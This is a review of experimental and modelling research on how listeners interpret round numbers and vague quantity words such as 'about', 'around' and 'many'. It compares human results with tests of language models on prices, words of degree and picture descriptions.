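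Two further experiments tested what people thought the speaker had conveyed. In the first, 236 people accepted or rejected paraphrases such as "According to what John said, there are 27–33 marbles in the red bowl". But someone who read "30" as approximate might have rejected this paraphrase because they had a different range in mind, and the practice questions had taught people to accept a range after "about" and reject it after "exactly". Katzir and Ariel therefore repeated the experiment with 234 people, without the practice questions and with "close to 30" in place of the range. The rates below combine round and sharp numbers.

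| Original statement | Accepted "27–33" | Accepted "close to 30" |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 30 | 6% | 21% |
| 30 | 10% | 37% |
| about 30 | 86% | 87% |

People read bare numbers much more like numbers with "exactly" than numbers with "about", and roundness made no clear difference to whether they accepted the loose paraphrases. The 37% probably overstates how many people read the bare number loosely, since 21% accepted "close to 30" even when the speaker had said "exactly 30". They presumably counted 30 itself as close to 30.

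The remaining experiment reused the statements and true counts from the "reasonable description" test, but asked another 420 people whether the speaker was right. When the count matched, 97% said yes, compared with 15% when it was off by 3, 10% at 7 and 7% at 14. People accepted round numbers more often than sharp ones only in a follow-up analysis of the counts that were off by 3, and only when the true count was lower than the stated one, by roughly 15% to 6%. Those lower counts are the best place to look for rounding, because a bowl with 27 marbles does not contain 30, whereas someone can accept "30" for a bowl with 33 without rounding. The effect may well be real, but most people still rejected the round number.

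Katzir and Ariel offer two explanations for why people accept that speakers may round but still read their numbers as exact. Listeners may save effort by taking the default meaning without considering the speaker's motives. Or a speaker who rounds may not be trying to communicate an approximation. In that case, an organiser who says "2,300" instead of 2,312 has chosen an easier message, and the listener takes it literally. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

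The results count more against Krifka's position than Lasersohn's. A halo is the inaccuracy that speakers are allowed, and people did allow more of it for round numbers. Round numbers may also have halos too narrow for this test to detect. Three marbles is 15% of 20, and in one of Krifka's examples "forty" covers only 38 to 42. A test with counts that were off by one would be fairer. However, people were not clearly more willing to accept an error of 3 on a larger number, where it is proportionally smaller, and "close to" sets no fixed width.

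### Whether "about" changes a round number

In contrast, *Hedging and rounding in numerical expressions* (Williams and Power, 2013) reports earlier user studies in which readers took bare round numbers as approximate and bare sharp numbers as precise. A hedge made readers take a sharp number as more approximate but didn't change how they read a round one. Williams and Power also found that writers hedge round numbers more often than sharp ones, and so seem to put hedges where they have the least effect on readers.

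Both teams agree that people read sharp numbers as exact unless a hedge is added, but the teams disagree about round numbers. In Katzir and Ariel's study, "about" raised acceptance of the range from 10% to 86%, and its effect was at least as large for round numbers as for sharp ones. If that is right, a round number needs "about" to sound approximate, which would explain where writers put their hedges.

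Studies that ask people for ranges support Katzir and Ariel, who cite Solt and Stevens (2018). Solt and Stevens asked people what range of numbers a sentence conveyed and found that 80% of answers for bare numbers were exact, for both round and sharp numbers. They described their materials too briefly for anyone to judge the result properly, but the pooled Mechanical Turk data support the same conclusion. Even if only a third of the bare numbers in that data were round, and every range wider than zero came from them, 82% of the ranges for round numbers would have had zero width.

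### Writers do round, and by more for larger numbers

Speakers and writers use round numbers loosely. People asked the time at 6:13 tend to say 6:15. People describing a car accident round the time more often when talking to a neighbour than when giving a witness statement at a police station.

Jigsaw puzzles allow a more exact check, because anyone can count the pieces. Linguists counted the pieces in 34 puzzles from 14 brands by hand and found that 19 puzzles didn't contain the number printed on the box. Lost pieces are an unlikely explanation, since the differences were mostly even numbers and often the same within a brand. Puzzles sold as 1,000 pieces, of which there were also 19, were off by 3.4 on average, and the largest puzzle, sold as 13,200 pieces, was off by 24. Larger puzzles were off by more pieces but not by a larger percentage, and no error was above 2%.

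Word counts suggest the same pattern in ordinary prose. In the British National Corpus, other numbers from 90 to 110 appear on average 5.7% as often as 100. For numbers within 10% of 1,000, the figure is 0.4%. So the larger a round number is, the more often people seem to use it for nearby values. Some of this difference isn't due to approximation, since people also set round targets and sell things in round quantities.

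The largest round number that Katzir and Ariel tested was 90, which leaves a gap in the evidence about readers. Someone who takes "30 marbles" as exact might take "2 million people" as a rough figure. Measurements may also differ from counts. Katzir and Ariel note that in a study by Beltrama and Schwarz (2022), 35 to 45% of participants, depending on what sort of person was speaking, accepted a round figure such as 200 as "right" for a measurement such as 207.06.

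### How the question shapes the answer

Much of the disagreement may come from what researchers asked. Katzir and Ariel's two experiments with 420 people used the same statements and true counts, yet a clear advantage for round numbers almost vanished when the question changed from "reasonable" to "right". People judging whether a description is reasonable are judging the speaker, who may have had a good reason to round, while people judging whether it is right are comparing it with the count. A reader who has just seen "33" next to "30" is likely to compare the two exactly.

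Ratings can also show differences that yes-or-no answers miss. Suppose someone is 70% sure that "$50" is exact and 90% sure that "$51" is. If a researcher asks for likelihoods, as Kao and colleagues (2014) did with prices, round numbers will look less exact than sharp ones. If the researcher asks for a single range, the same person may type 50 to 50 and 51 to 51, and the difference disappears. Both findings would be correct, but neither would show that people usually read round numbers as approximate.

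Katzir and Ariel didn't ask people what they believed. A reader can understand John to have said that there are exactly 30 marbles and still suspect that he didn't count them. To measure belief, a researcher would have to ask how many marbles the reader thinks are in the bowl and how far off the figure could be.

Writing "about" before an approximate round number is the safer choice for a writer. If Katzir and Ariel are right, most readers would miss the uncertainty without it. If Williams and Power are right, it only adds an unnecessary word. Switching to a sharp number would be worse in either case, because both teams found that people read sharp numbers as exact.

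Rounding can still help readers remember figures. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* reports a randomized experiment in which people read news stories with either precise or rounded figures. Those who saw rounded figures were better at recalling roughly what the precise values were. So it makes sense to round for the reader's memory and to state the uncertainty separately. An organiser who knows that 2,312 people marched can safely print "2,300", since a reader who takes it as exact will be wrong by about half a percent. But a reporter whose estimate runs from 2,000 to 2,600 needs to print the range.

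## How a listener infers a range from a vague phrase

When a reporter writes that "around 20" people came, readers have to infer the range. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* describes how they could do this with Bayesian reasoning, by starting with prior probabilities and adjusting them to fit the new information. Its central idea is that a listener doesn't know how wide a range the speaker has in mind, and so considers many widths. The listener then concludes that 19 is more likely than 15, even though "around" does not literally single out any number.

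### Many possible widths at once

"*x* is around *n*" means that *x* is between *n* − *y* and *n* + *y*, but leaves the half-width *y* open. If 26 people came, "between 15 and 25" is false, while "around 20" is not clearly false. This counts against the theory that such words extend a number halfway to its neighbours, which would fix "around 20" at 15 to 25 when people are counting in tens. "Around" also differs from "between" when used with "exactly", since "between exactly 60 and exactly 80 people" makes sense but "around exactly 70 people" does not.

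The listener begins with one set of prior probabilities for the count and another for the half-width. The account treats the two as independent, because the count is a fact about the party and the half-width is a fact about how people use a word. Each combination of a count *k* and a half-width *i* therefore has the probability P(*x* = *k*) × P(*y* = *i*). "Around *n*" rules out every combination in which *k* is further than *i* from *n*. To find the new probability of a count, the listener adds up the remaining combinations that include it:

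P(*x* = *k* | around *n*) ∝ P(*x* = *k*) × Σ P(*y* = *i*), summed over every *i* ≥ |*n* − *k*|

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener must divide each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Numbers near *n* get higher probabilities because more terms go into their sums. When *n* is 20, for example, the count 20 is compatible with every half-width, while 15 is compatible only with half-widths of 5 or more.

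### "Around 20", worked through

Suppose the range is centered on 20, the half-widths 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely, and the listener has no reason to expect one count more than another. Then 20 fits all six half-widths, 19 and 21 fit five each, and so on down to 15 and 25, which fit one each. That makes 36 combinations of number and half-width, so 20 has a probability of 6/36 and 15 has 1/36. With "between 15 and 25", each of the same eleven numbers has a probability of 1/11.

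Now suppose the listener knows that the guests ate at a table for 19. Extra guests could have squeezed in, but before hearing the phrase, the listener considers each number up to 19 three times as likely as each number above it. The listener therefore multiplies the weights for 15 to 19 by three, which raises the total from 36 to 66.

| Guests | "Around 20", flat prior | "Between 15 and 25", flat prior | "Around 20", table for 19 | "Between 15 and 25", table for 19 |
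|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| 17 | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| 19 | 14% | 9% | 23% | 14% |
| 20 | 17% | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| 21 | 14% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| 25 | 3% | 9% | 2% | 5% |

With the table for 19, the most likely number is 19, although the speaker said 20. But "around" raises the probability of 20 relative to 15 sixfold under both priors. With the flat prior, 20 and 15 began equally likely, and 20 ended up six times as likely. With the table, 20 began a third as likely as 15 and ended up twice as likely. "Between" leaves such ratios unchanged. The paper proves that "around" raises the probability of the nearer of two numbers relative to the other whatever the prior, so researchers can test the prediction without knowing what each participant expected.

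The listener also learns about the width. A half-width of 5 allows eleven counts, so its probability rises from 1/6 to 11/36, while the probability of a half-width of 0 falls to 1/36. In an earlier version of the account, the widths kept their prior probabilities, which would give 20 a probability of 31% and 15 a probability of 1.5%, a much sharper peak. The earlier version has some merit, because speakers choose the number to fit what they saw, so the truth of a statement is not much evidence that its range is wide.

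The account does not specify which widths listeners expect. In the paper's example, the half-width for "around 20" can be anything from 0 to 20, so even an attendance of zero has a probability of 1 in 441. But Ferson and colleagues' formula predicts a typical range for "about 20" that is only 4.5 wide, or roughly 18 to 22. The paper suggests that people leave out numbers they consider very unlikely but not impossible. That can't be the whole explanation, because the numbers 18 to 22 have a combined probability of only 22% with half-widths from 0 to 20, compared with 67% with half-widths from 0 to 5. Readers apparently expect narrow ranges much more often than wide ones.

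### Asking people to draw the probabilities

In *An experimental investigation of the around / between contrast*, Hénot-Mortier, Verheyen and colleagues tested whether people who read "around" think numbers in the middle of the range are more likely. Participants read that Peter had been at Mary's party and didn't know exactly how many people were there, but said there were "around" 40, 50 or 60, depending on the participant. They moved two sliders along a bar from 0 to 120 to mark the range the number should fall in. They then drew a histogram by setting a vertical slider for each number in that range to show how likely it was.

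Each person also did both tasks for a "between" sentence that the program built from their own answer. Someone who had marked 35 to 45 for "around 40" would read "between 35 and 45", so the two sentences covered roughly the same numbers. To measure how peaked a histogram was, the researchers took pairs of numbers at different distances from the centre, divided the nearer number's probability by the further one's, and averaged the results, so a flat histogram scores 1. They left out the numbers printed in the sentences, because mentioning 40 may make people think of "exactly 40".

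| Experiment | People analysed | Order of the tasks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | "around" fourth and "between" eighth, among six other phrases | 0.49 |
| 2 | 122 | "around" first, "between" straight after | 0.64 |
| 3 | 240 | both ranges first, then both histograms in random order | 0.30 |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference as a multiple of the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In all three experiments, people drew more peaked histograms after "around" than after "between". In the first, however, "between" always came later, and people drew flatter histograms as they went along, so fatigue could have produced some of the difference. The second experiment removed the other phrases but kept this order, and only the third randomized it.

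The third result is therefore the most reliable. Its effect is less than half the size of the second's, so order probably did inflate the earlier figures. A conference poster by Hénot-Mortier and colleagues reports an even smaller effect, 0.24. In it, 162 of the 240 participants drew a more peaked histogram after "around". A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries, but the other 78 participants, about a third, did not behave as predicted.

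Charts of the average answers can mislead. If everyone drew a flat histogram over a different range centered on 40, the average histogram would peak at 40, because every range would include it. A group of listeners who each had a fixed range in mind would then look like one listener who was unsure of the range. The researchers avoided this problem in their statistical tests by comparing each person's two histograms.

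The experiments support the prediction more than they support this particular account, because any theory in which "around" favours central numbers would fit the results, including the earlier version with the sharper peak. A stricter test would also ask people for their probabilities before they read the sentence, then check whether those probabilities changed by the amount the formula gives. Participants also read that Peter didn't know the number, so the results don't show what people infer when the speaker may have counted.

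### Why a vague word can be more informative than a range

A vague phrase can convey the speaker's best guess. It is also harder to prove wrong, so vague language is commonly explained as caution, but "between 2 and 97 guests" is just as cautious as "about 45 guests" and less informative. Suppose someone leaves a party certain that there were between 40 and 100 people and 80% sure that there were between 60 and 80, with a best guess of 70. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but leaves out the best guess. "Between 60 and 80" has a one in five chance of being wrong. "I am 80% confident that there were between 60 and 80" is accurate but long. "Around 70" is short, gives the best guess and doesn't completely rule out any number.

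Égré and Spector make the comparison exact with a simplified example in which attendance is a multiple of ten from 0 to 80. The speaker has ruled out 0 and 80 and strongly suspects 40. The listener initially treats all nine counts as equally likely, and does the same for the range's possible half-widths of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| Attendance | Speaker's probability | Listener's, after "between 10 and 70" | Listener's, after "around 40" |
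|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 80, each | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 and 70, each | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 20 and 60, each | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 30 and 50, each | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

They measure the gap between the two people's beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where P*ₒ* is the speaker's probability and P*ₘ* is the listener's after the message:

D = Σ P*ₒ*(*k*) × log(P*ₒ*(*k*) / P*ₘ*(*k*))

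The logarithm measures how much more surprised the listener would be than the speaker to learn that attendance was *k*. The sum averages this over all counts, weighted by the speaker's probabilities, and is zero if their beliefs match. It is 0.89 for "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 for "around 40", so the vague phrase leaves the listener's beliefs closer to the speaker's.

"Between 30 and 50" does worse than either, even though the speaker is 96% sure of it, because a listener who takes it literally gives 10, 20, 60 and 70 a probability of zero. The divergence is infinite whenever the listener rules out something the speaker considers possible. The result depends on this harsh rule. If the listener kept back 4% for the six counts outside the range, the divergence for "between 30 and 50" would be 0.24, well below the 0.65 for "around 40". Real listeners may well allow that much. Égré and Spector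 also exclude phrases that state a probability, which they call cumbersome, and accept that the vague word would lose its advantage if speakers could spell out all their probabilities without effort. The example proves that a vague word can beat every precise range when listeners take ranges literally, but not that this happens often.

The economist Barton Lipman had proved that a vague language can never do better than a precise one. The two results are compatible, though they seem opposed, because Lipman defines vagueness differently from Égré and Spector. For Lipman, a language is vague if a speaker who observes the same thing twice may describe it with different words. By that definition, someone is vague if they call a square a "rectangle" half the time and a "rhombus" the other half, even though both words have exact definitions and a square fits both. Égré and Spector call a word vague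 if its meaning has an open parameter, like the half-width in "around". A speaker who always says "around 40" in the situation above therefore uses a vague word in a way that Lipman would count as precise.

A more important limit is that the account assumes the speaker is uncertain, but people also round figures they know. If a teacher who counted 19 children says "around 20", a listener who follows the formula will think 20 the most likely number. The listener isn't badly misled, since 19 is still more likely than 10 or 30, but the account can't explain why the teacher chose the phrase. It also leaves out the role of round numbers. "Around 18 children" would be strange for the teacher to say after an exact count, but a natural enough estimate from someone adding up half-remembered rows of seats. The paper suggests treating round numbers as taking less effort to say or remember, but doesn't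 develop the idea.

### Listeners who reason about speakers

The Rational Speech Act model is a more general framework for such reasoning. It has three steps. A literal listener, L₀, believes whatever the words literally mean. A speaker, S₁, chooses an utterance *u* by considering how likely the literal listener is to arrive at the intended meaning *m*, with a penalty for the utterance's cost C(*u*). A pragmatic listener, L₁, then works backwards from the speaker's choice:

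L₀(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*m*) if *u* is true of *m*, and 0 otherwise

S₁(*u* | *m*) ∝ L₀(*m* | *u*) × e^(−C(*u*))

L₁(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*m*) × S₁(*u* | *m*)

Suppose a party had either 20 or 30 guests, with equal probability, and the speaker knows which. The speaker can say "at least 20" or "30", and both are equally easy to say. A literal listener who hears "at least 20" gives each count a probability of 1/2, and one who hears "30" is certain there were 30. If there were 20 guests, the speaker has to say "at least 20". If there were 30, the literal listener is twice as likely to pick the right count after hearing "30", so the speaker says "30" two thirds of the time and "at least 20" one third of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "at least 20" therefore gives 20 a probability of 3/4, because someone who knew there were 30 would probably have said so.

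*On the Optimality of Vagueness* applies these steps to "around". Its speaker is uncertain about the number, and is more likely to choose a message that brings the listener's beliefs closer to the speaker's own. In a simulation with numbers from 0 to 8, the speaker could say "exactly 4", "around 4" or one of four "between" phrases. A speaker who thought anything from 1 to 7 possible but the middle more likely chose "around 4" 66% of the time, while a speaker who thought all seven numbers equally likely chose it 15% of the time. After several more rounds of speaker and listener reasoning about each other, these rates were 94% and 6%. A listener can then infer that a speaker who says "around 4" has a best guess, and that one who says "between 1 and 7" probably doesn't.

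The simulation shows that such a convention could sustain itself, but not that English speakers follow one, since its settings are illustrative. It also assumes that speaker and listener start with the same prior, which they often don't. A reporter who has covered the march for years and a reader who has never heard of it will expect crowds of very different sizes.

### Exaggerated and rounded prices

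The basic Rational Speech Act model can't explain exaggeration. If a kettle cost $50, its buyer would never say that it cost $10,000, because a literal listener would then give $50 a probability of zero. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, solved this by giving speakers more than one possible goal. Their speaker may want to convey the price *s*, an attitude *a* (whether the item was too expensive), or both. The speaker may also care about the exact price or only about the price to the nearest ten. The function *g* keeps only the part of the meaning that matters to the speaker, and the speaker adds up the literal listener's probabilities for every price and attitude that match on that part:

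S₁(*u* | *s*, *a*, *g*) ∝ Σ L₀(*s*′, *a*′ | *u*) × e^(−C(*u*)), summed over every *s*′, *a*′ with *g*(*s*′, *a*′) = *g*(*s*, *a*)

L₁(*s*, *a* | *u*) ∝ Σ P(*s*) × P(*a* | *s*) × P(*g*) × S₁(*u* | *s*, *a*, *g*), summed over every goal *g*

If the buyer only wants to complain, "$10,000" works well, because a literal listener will conclude that the buyer was unhappy with the price. The pragmatic listener knows that kettles almost never cost that much, so it infers a complaint about a much lower price. Rounding works much as in Krifka's argument about "forty". A buyer who paid $51 and cares only about the nearest ten can say "$50", and because the model penalizes sharp numbers more than round ones, "$51" suggests an exact price. The model therefore explains why someone who knows the exact figure would give a round one, which the account of "around" does not.

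To measure the priors, the researchers first had thirty people rate how likely various prices were for an electric kettle, a watch and a laptop, and another thirty rate how likely a buyer would be to find each price expensive. In the main experiment, 120 people on Mechanical Turk each read 15 short scenes in which a friend asks whether an item was expensive and the buyer names a price. The prices were $50, $500, $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000, plus non-round prices one to three dollars away from these. For each scene, participants rated how likely the item was to have cost each of ten amounts.

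The model's predictions correlated at 0.968 with the average ratings. People were more likely to infer a lower price when the stated one was implausible for the item. They also favoured the exact reading less for round numbers than for sharp ones, and this relative difference is compatible with Katzir and Ariel's results. Kao and colleagues also tried simpler models on "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars", but only the full model came close to the human answers. Without any choice of goals, the model's interpretation was literal. When the speaker could only choose between being exact and approximate, the model allowed only $1,000 or $1,001. When the speaker could only choose between conveying price and attitude, the interpretation shifted towards ordinary kettle prices.

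The high correlation is weaker evidence for the model's account of round numbers than for its account of exaggeration. The researchers fitted the model's penalty for using sharp numbers to the data. Any penalty from 1.1 to 3.7 times that for a round number gave nearly the same correlation, so they chose 3.4, which best matched the difference between round and sharp numbers. They also flattened the model's probabilities, reasoning that people avoid the ends of a rating scale. This adjustment made a price that the model considered 10,000 times as likely as another only ten times as likely. The model predicts the pattern of people's answers well, but its unadjusted probabilities are far more extreme than people's answers.

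In another experiment, 160 people learned both the true price and the price the buyer stated, then rated how likely the buyer was to think the item was expensive. For the same true price, they gave higher ratings when the buyer had exaggerated. The correlation with the model was lower here, at 0.775, but the human ratings were noisy. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) and *CogGym* (2026) have since used the price task to compare language models with people.

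## How language models read approximate numbers and words of degree

Ferson and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest values of "about 2,300". Nobody seems to have asked language models the same question, about either that phrase or "on the order of 2,300". Researchers have tested recent models on probability words, for instance in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). Their work on approximate quantities has asked models related questions: what a kettle really cost if its buyer says "$50", how competent someone sounds who says "about $500", how much time to give a task that deserves "slightly more", and whether a picture shows "many" apples. The answers give some idea of how a model would interpret "about 2,300", but not the range it would assign.

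### Round and sharp prices

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave three models the price task that Kao and colleagues had given to people. The models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 and have since had successors. For example, a model read that a buyer said "It cost $47" and rated how likely it was that the item cost $50, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (extremely likely). The researchers asked each question ten times, averaged the ratings, and scaled the averages into probabilities that added up to 1 for each stated price.

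The models' answers correlated with people's at 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.53 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini, whereas the Rational Speech Act model had reached 0.968. The language models tended to take prices literally. People who hear that a kettle cost $10,000 infer that the buyer is exaggerating, but only Claude became steadily more likely to infer exaggeration as the stated price rose. People also think a buyer who overstates a known price is more likely to find the item expensive than one who states it accurately. GPT-4o-mini rated the two buyers about the same, and Claude rated the one who exaggerated as less likely to find it expensive.

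People read sharp prices, such as "$51", slightly more exactly than round ones, such as "$50", but the models read round prices much more exactly than sharp ones. The researchers measured how exactly a model read a price by taking the probability of the stated price and subtracting the probability of other prices within three dollars of it.

Most participants in Katzir and Ariel's experiments read round numbers as exact too, which makes it less certain how a model should read them to match people. A model that takes "$50" to mean exactly $50 may be reading it much as people do. But neither side in that dispute expects "$51" to sound more approximate than "$50".

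### Whether the fault is in knowledge or reasoning

A model might misread "$10,000" because it doesn't know what kettles cost. To check, Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the models how likely various prices were when no buyer had said anything. The answers correlated with people's at 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.93 for Claude and 0.92 for Gemini. The models were also fairly good at judging whether a buyer would find a given price expensive, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97.

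The researchers then put each model's priors into the Rational Speech Act equations. The results correlated with human answers at more than 0.9, but with the same model's direct answers at 0.64 or less. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge they need but fail to reason with it.

This argument works better for exaggeration than for rounding. In the equations, "$51" sounds exact because of the penalty for sharp numbers, which the researchers fitted to the human answers, so the good fit doesn't show that the language models have learned when people round. The correlations for price priors don't show this either, because they mostly reflect large differences, such as the one between $50 and $10,000. They would drop only slightly if a model gave $50 a somewhat higher probability than $51 for every item. Such a model would favor $50 whatever the buyer said, which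 could produce the reversed pattern.

In a further test, Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the models how likely a speaker with a particular goal would be to name each price, and added those answers to the equations. The correlation with people's responses fell to between 0.76 and 0.80. The researchers accept that this may be partly because the models have a poorer sense of what speakers tend to say.

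### What a worked example adds

If the models had the knowledge but didn't use it, showing them how to reason might help. The researchers added a worked example to the prompt, in which Anne says that her new toaster cost $1,000. The example lists what Anne might want to convey, states that toasters rarely cost that much, and ends with the conclusion that she is probably complaining about the price. They also tried two shorter versions, one with only the reasoning about Anne's goals and one with only the reasoning about usual prices. The table gives each model's correlation with people.

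| Worked example in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Speaker's goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Goals and usual prices | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Usual prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The full example helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini considerably and Claude only a little, but the example about usual prices helped all three models more. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe the gains from the partial examples as "comparable" and acknowledge that a model may not need every step of the theory. Their figures support the stronger conclusion that most of the benefit seems to come from the information that toasters don't cost $1,000, and that the part about the speaker's goals, which makes the theory distinctive, adds little by itself.

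The comparison isn't entirely fair to the full example, though. As printed, the full example ends with the question of how likely Anne is to think the toaster expensive, while the question in the shorter ones is how likely it is that the toaster cost $50. The test questions take the second form, so the shorter examples may have helped partly by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

All three examples also involve exaggeration. The correlations cover all prices together, so they could rise substantially even if the models still interpreted "$50" more exactly than "$51".

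### The price task on newer models

*CogGym* uses 258 psychology experiments, including the price task, to compare people with 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Its main results are averages across experiments.

These averages don't show whether newer models still take exaggerated prices literally or read round numbers more exactly than sharp ones, so both findings still cover only three models from 2024.

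On average across the experiments, larger and more recent models matched people better, which suggests slow improvement. The best of them reached an average *R*² of only 0.59 on the experiments that used text. *R*² is the square of the correlation, and 1 would be a perfect match. The corresponding figure between two halves of the human participants was 0.93.

### How someone who says "about $500" sounds

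The closest study to a test of "about", *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026), examines what the word implies about the speaker. It used an experiment in which 371 people read short dialogues. In one, Jamie's bicycle has been stolen, and Jamie tells an insurance agent that it cost either "$500" or "about $500". In another version, Jamie says the same to a friend who is casually thinking of buying a bicycle. People found the speaker who left out "about" more competent, knowledgeable, well-prepared and helpful, but also more pedantic. For most of these traits, "about" lowered ratings more with the insurance agent than with the friend.

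GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same speakers on the same seven-point scales. All three reproduced the direction of all ten clear effects in the human data. They evidently distinguish "about $500" from "$500" and give the difference more weight on an insurance claim.

The models were less accurate on the size of the effects. If people rate the speaker who says "$500" half a point more competent and a model rates that speaker a full point more competent, the model's effect is twice the human one. Mühlenbernd divided each model effect by the human one and averaged how far the ratios were from 1. The result was 0.39 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.54 for Claude and 1.48 for Gemini, which often exaggerated effects by a factor of two or three.

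Prompts changed these figures a lot. When the models first had to consider what the speaker might know and want, Claude's error fell to 0.31 and Gemini's to 0.85, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. When the prompt included an example that focused on whether an approximate answer suited the situation, Claude's error rose to 0.72 and Gemini's to 2.09. Reasoning about the speaker thus helped Claude and Gemini here, although it had added little to the price task, probably because these questions are about the speaker and the price questions are mainly about the kettle.

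None of this shows what range of amounts a model takes "about $500" to cover. A model could think Jamie slightly less competent for using the phrase whether it took the phrase to mean $495 to $505 or $300 to $700.

### From "slightly" to "drastically"

Words of degree, such as "slightly" and "substantially", raise a similar problem when a model has to act on them. An AI agent told to increase a budget slightly has to pick the number itself. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, interprets such words. The model controlled how a group of architects divided their time among three tasks, and received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation". Tabach tried ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", in 6,620 runs. Half the runs used a setting that makes the model's output as predictable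 as possible, and half allowed more randomness. The results below are from the predictable runs, but the others followed much the same pattern.

When the instruction didn't mention the current share, the ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to a share of 50%. "Moderately" led to a lower share, 45%, perhaps because the model read it as advice to be moderate. The five stronger words led to 60, 65 or 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70%.

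The 50% is hard to interpret because the model had no starting figure to increase slightly, and Tabach didn't test an instruction without a word of degree. The model may have chosen 50% for any request for more innovation.

In most runs, the instruction gave the current share, which ranged from 0 to 89%. Tabach then ranked the new shares and measured how much of the variation in rank each factor could explain by itself. The current share explained 78% and the word explained 8%. Tabach concludes that context dominates word choice.

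But the starting share would have explained far more of the variation in the new share than the choice of word would, even if the model had given every word a fixed meaning. If "slightly" always added 2 percentage points and "drastically" always added 10, a starting share of 10% would rise to between 12% and 20%, and one of 75% would rise to between 77% and 85%. The starting share would explain nearly all of the difference between these results.

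The size of the increases is better evidence. When the share started at 0 or 5%, the stronger words raised it about 40 points more than the weaker ones did. The gap was 5 points when the share started at 50%, and zero when it started at 75%, where the median answer was 80% for all ten words. Some narrowing makes sense because a higher starting share leaves less room for an increase, but 75% still leaves 25 points, enough for "drastically" to mean more than "slightly". For starting shares up to 25%, the word explained 65% of the variation and the starting share only 13%, so the overall figures don't show that the word mattered most in this range.

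When the share started at 89%, the model sometimes left it unchanged. It always made a small increase for the weaker words, but never changed the share for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", and did so only once in 30 runs for "dramatically". For "drastically", it nearly always changed the share, typically raising it to about 91%. A user would hardly expect "dramatically" and "drastically" to produce such different results.

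These results come from one small model and one artificial task, and cover only increases. Tabach chose the order of the words without checking it with people, and has no human answers for comparison. People might well treat "slightly" and "mildly" alike. Similarly, a model that gave "about", "around", "roughly" and "approximately" the same range would be treating them much as people do.

Tabach also noticed that the model tended to give round answers when the starting share was round, such as 25%, and more precise ones when it was a number like 18%. Tabach saw this pattern in a chart and did not test it formally. If the pattern holds up, a model may respond to how precise a number is, as people do when they interpret "about 4,730" as a narrower range than "about 2,000".

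### "Few", "some" and "many" in pictures

Words such as "few" and "many" express vague quantities without naming a number. Pictures are convenient for studying these words because researchers can count the objects shown. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people on 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 objects of one kind. Participants used a slider to rate the accuracy of statements such as "There are many apples in the image." As the number of objects rose, they rated "many" and "a lot of" as more accurate, and "few" and "a few" as less accurate. Ratings for "some" also fell, but less steeply.

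The researchers compared these ratings with answers from five models that accept both pictures and text: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Molmo and two LLaVA models. They questioned the models in three ways, and the answers depended heavily on the method.

They first measured how likely each model was to produce each sentence when asked to describe the amount of objects. Only the two LLaVA models behaved much like people, with correlations from 0.21 for "some" to 0.54 for "a lot of". InstructBLIP and Molmo didn't distinguish between the words. Even the LLaVA models stopped resembling people when asked simply how they would describe the image.

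Next, the researchers asked the models for a rating from 0 to 100, the task closest to what people had done. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP mostly failed to give a number. The other three gave ratings near 0 or 100, as if a statement had to be either right or wrong. The LLaVA models accepted "some" however many objects there were. People didn't rate it that way, though the models' ratings are defensible if "some apples" means only that there are apples.

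In the final test, the models had to pick the most accurate statement from a list. Molmo, which had failed to tell the words apart in the first test, now matched people moderately well. Wong and colleagues conclude that a model does not judge a word by the probabilities that govern its own use of the word. A model's answer to "What does 'many' mean?" is therefore weak evidence of how it will use "many" in a report, which is another example of the gap between reading and writing.

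All five models are now old, and a model that miscounts the apples will also seem to misuse "many". To deal with the counting problem, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed people and models pictures of 100 black squares and white circles. For each picture, the participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares and estimated what percentage of the objects were squares. By comparing the word with the estimate, the researchers could see what a model meant by the word even if it had counted badly.

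Researchers tested 240 people in six languages, along with five models. Two of these, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. They estimated percentages better than the other models and mostly put words such as "many" and "most" in a sensible order, but the ranges they used the words for differed from people's. Use of "most" peaked at 91 to 100% of the objects for people and between 51 and 70% for the reasoning models. For "many", the middle half of people's answers ran from 40 to 80%, compared with 30 to 50% for the reasoning models. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, often said "most" when its own estimate was below half.

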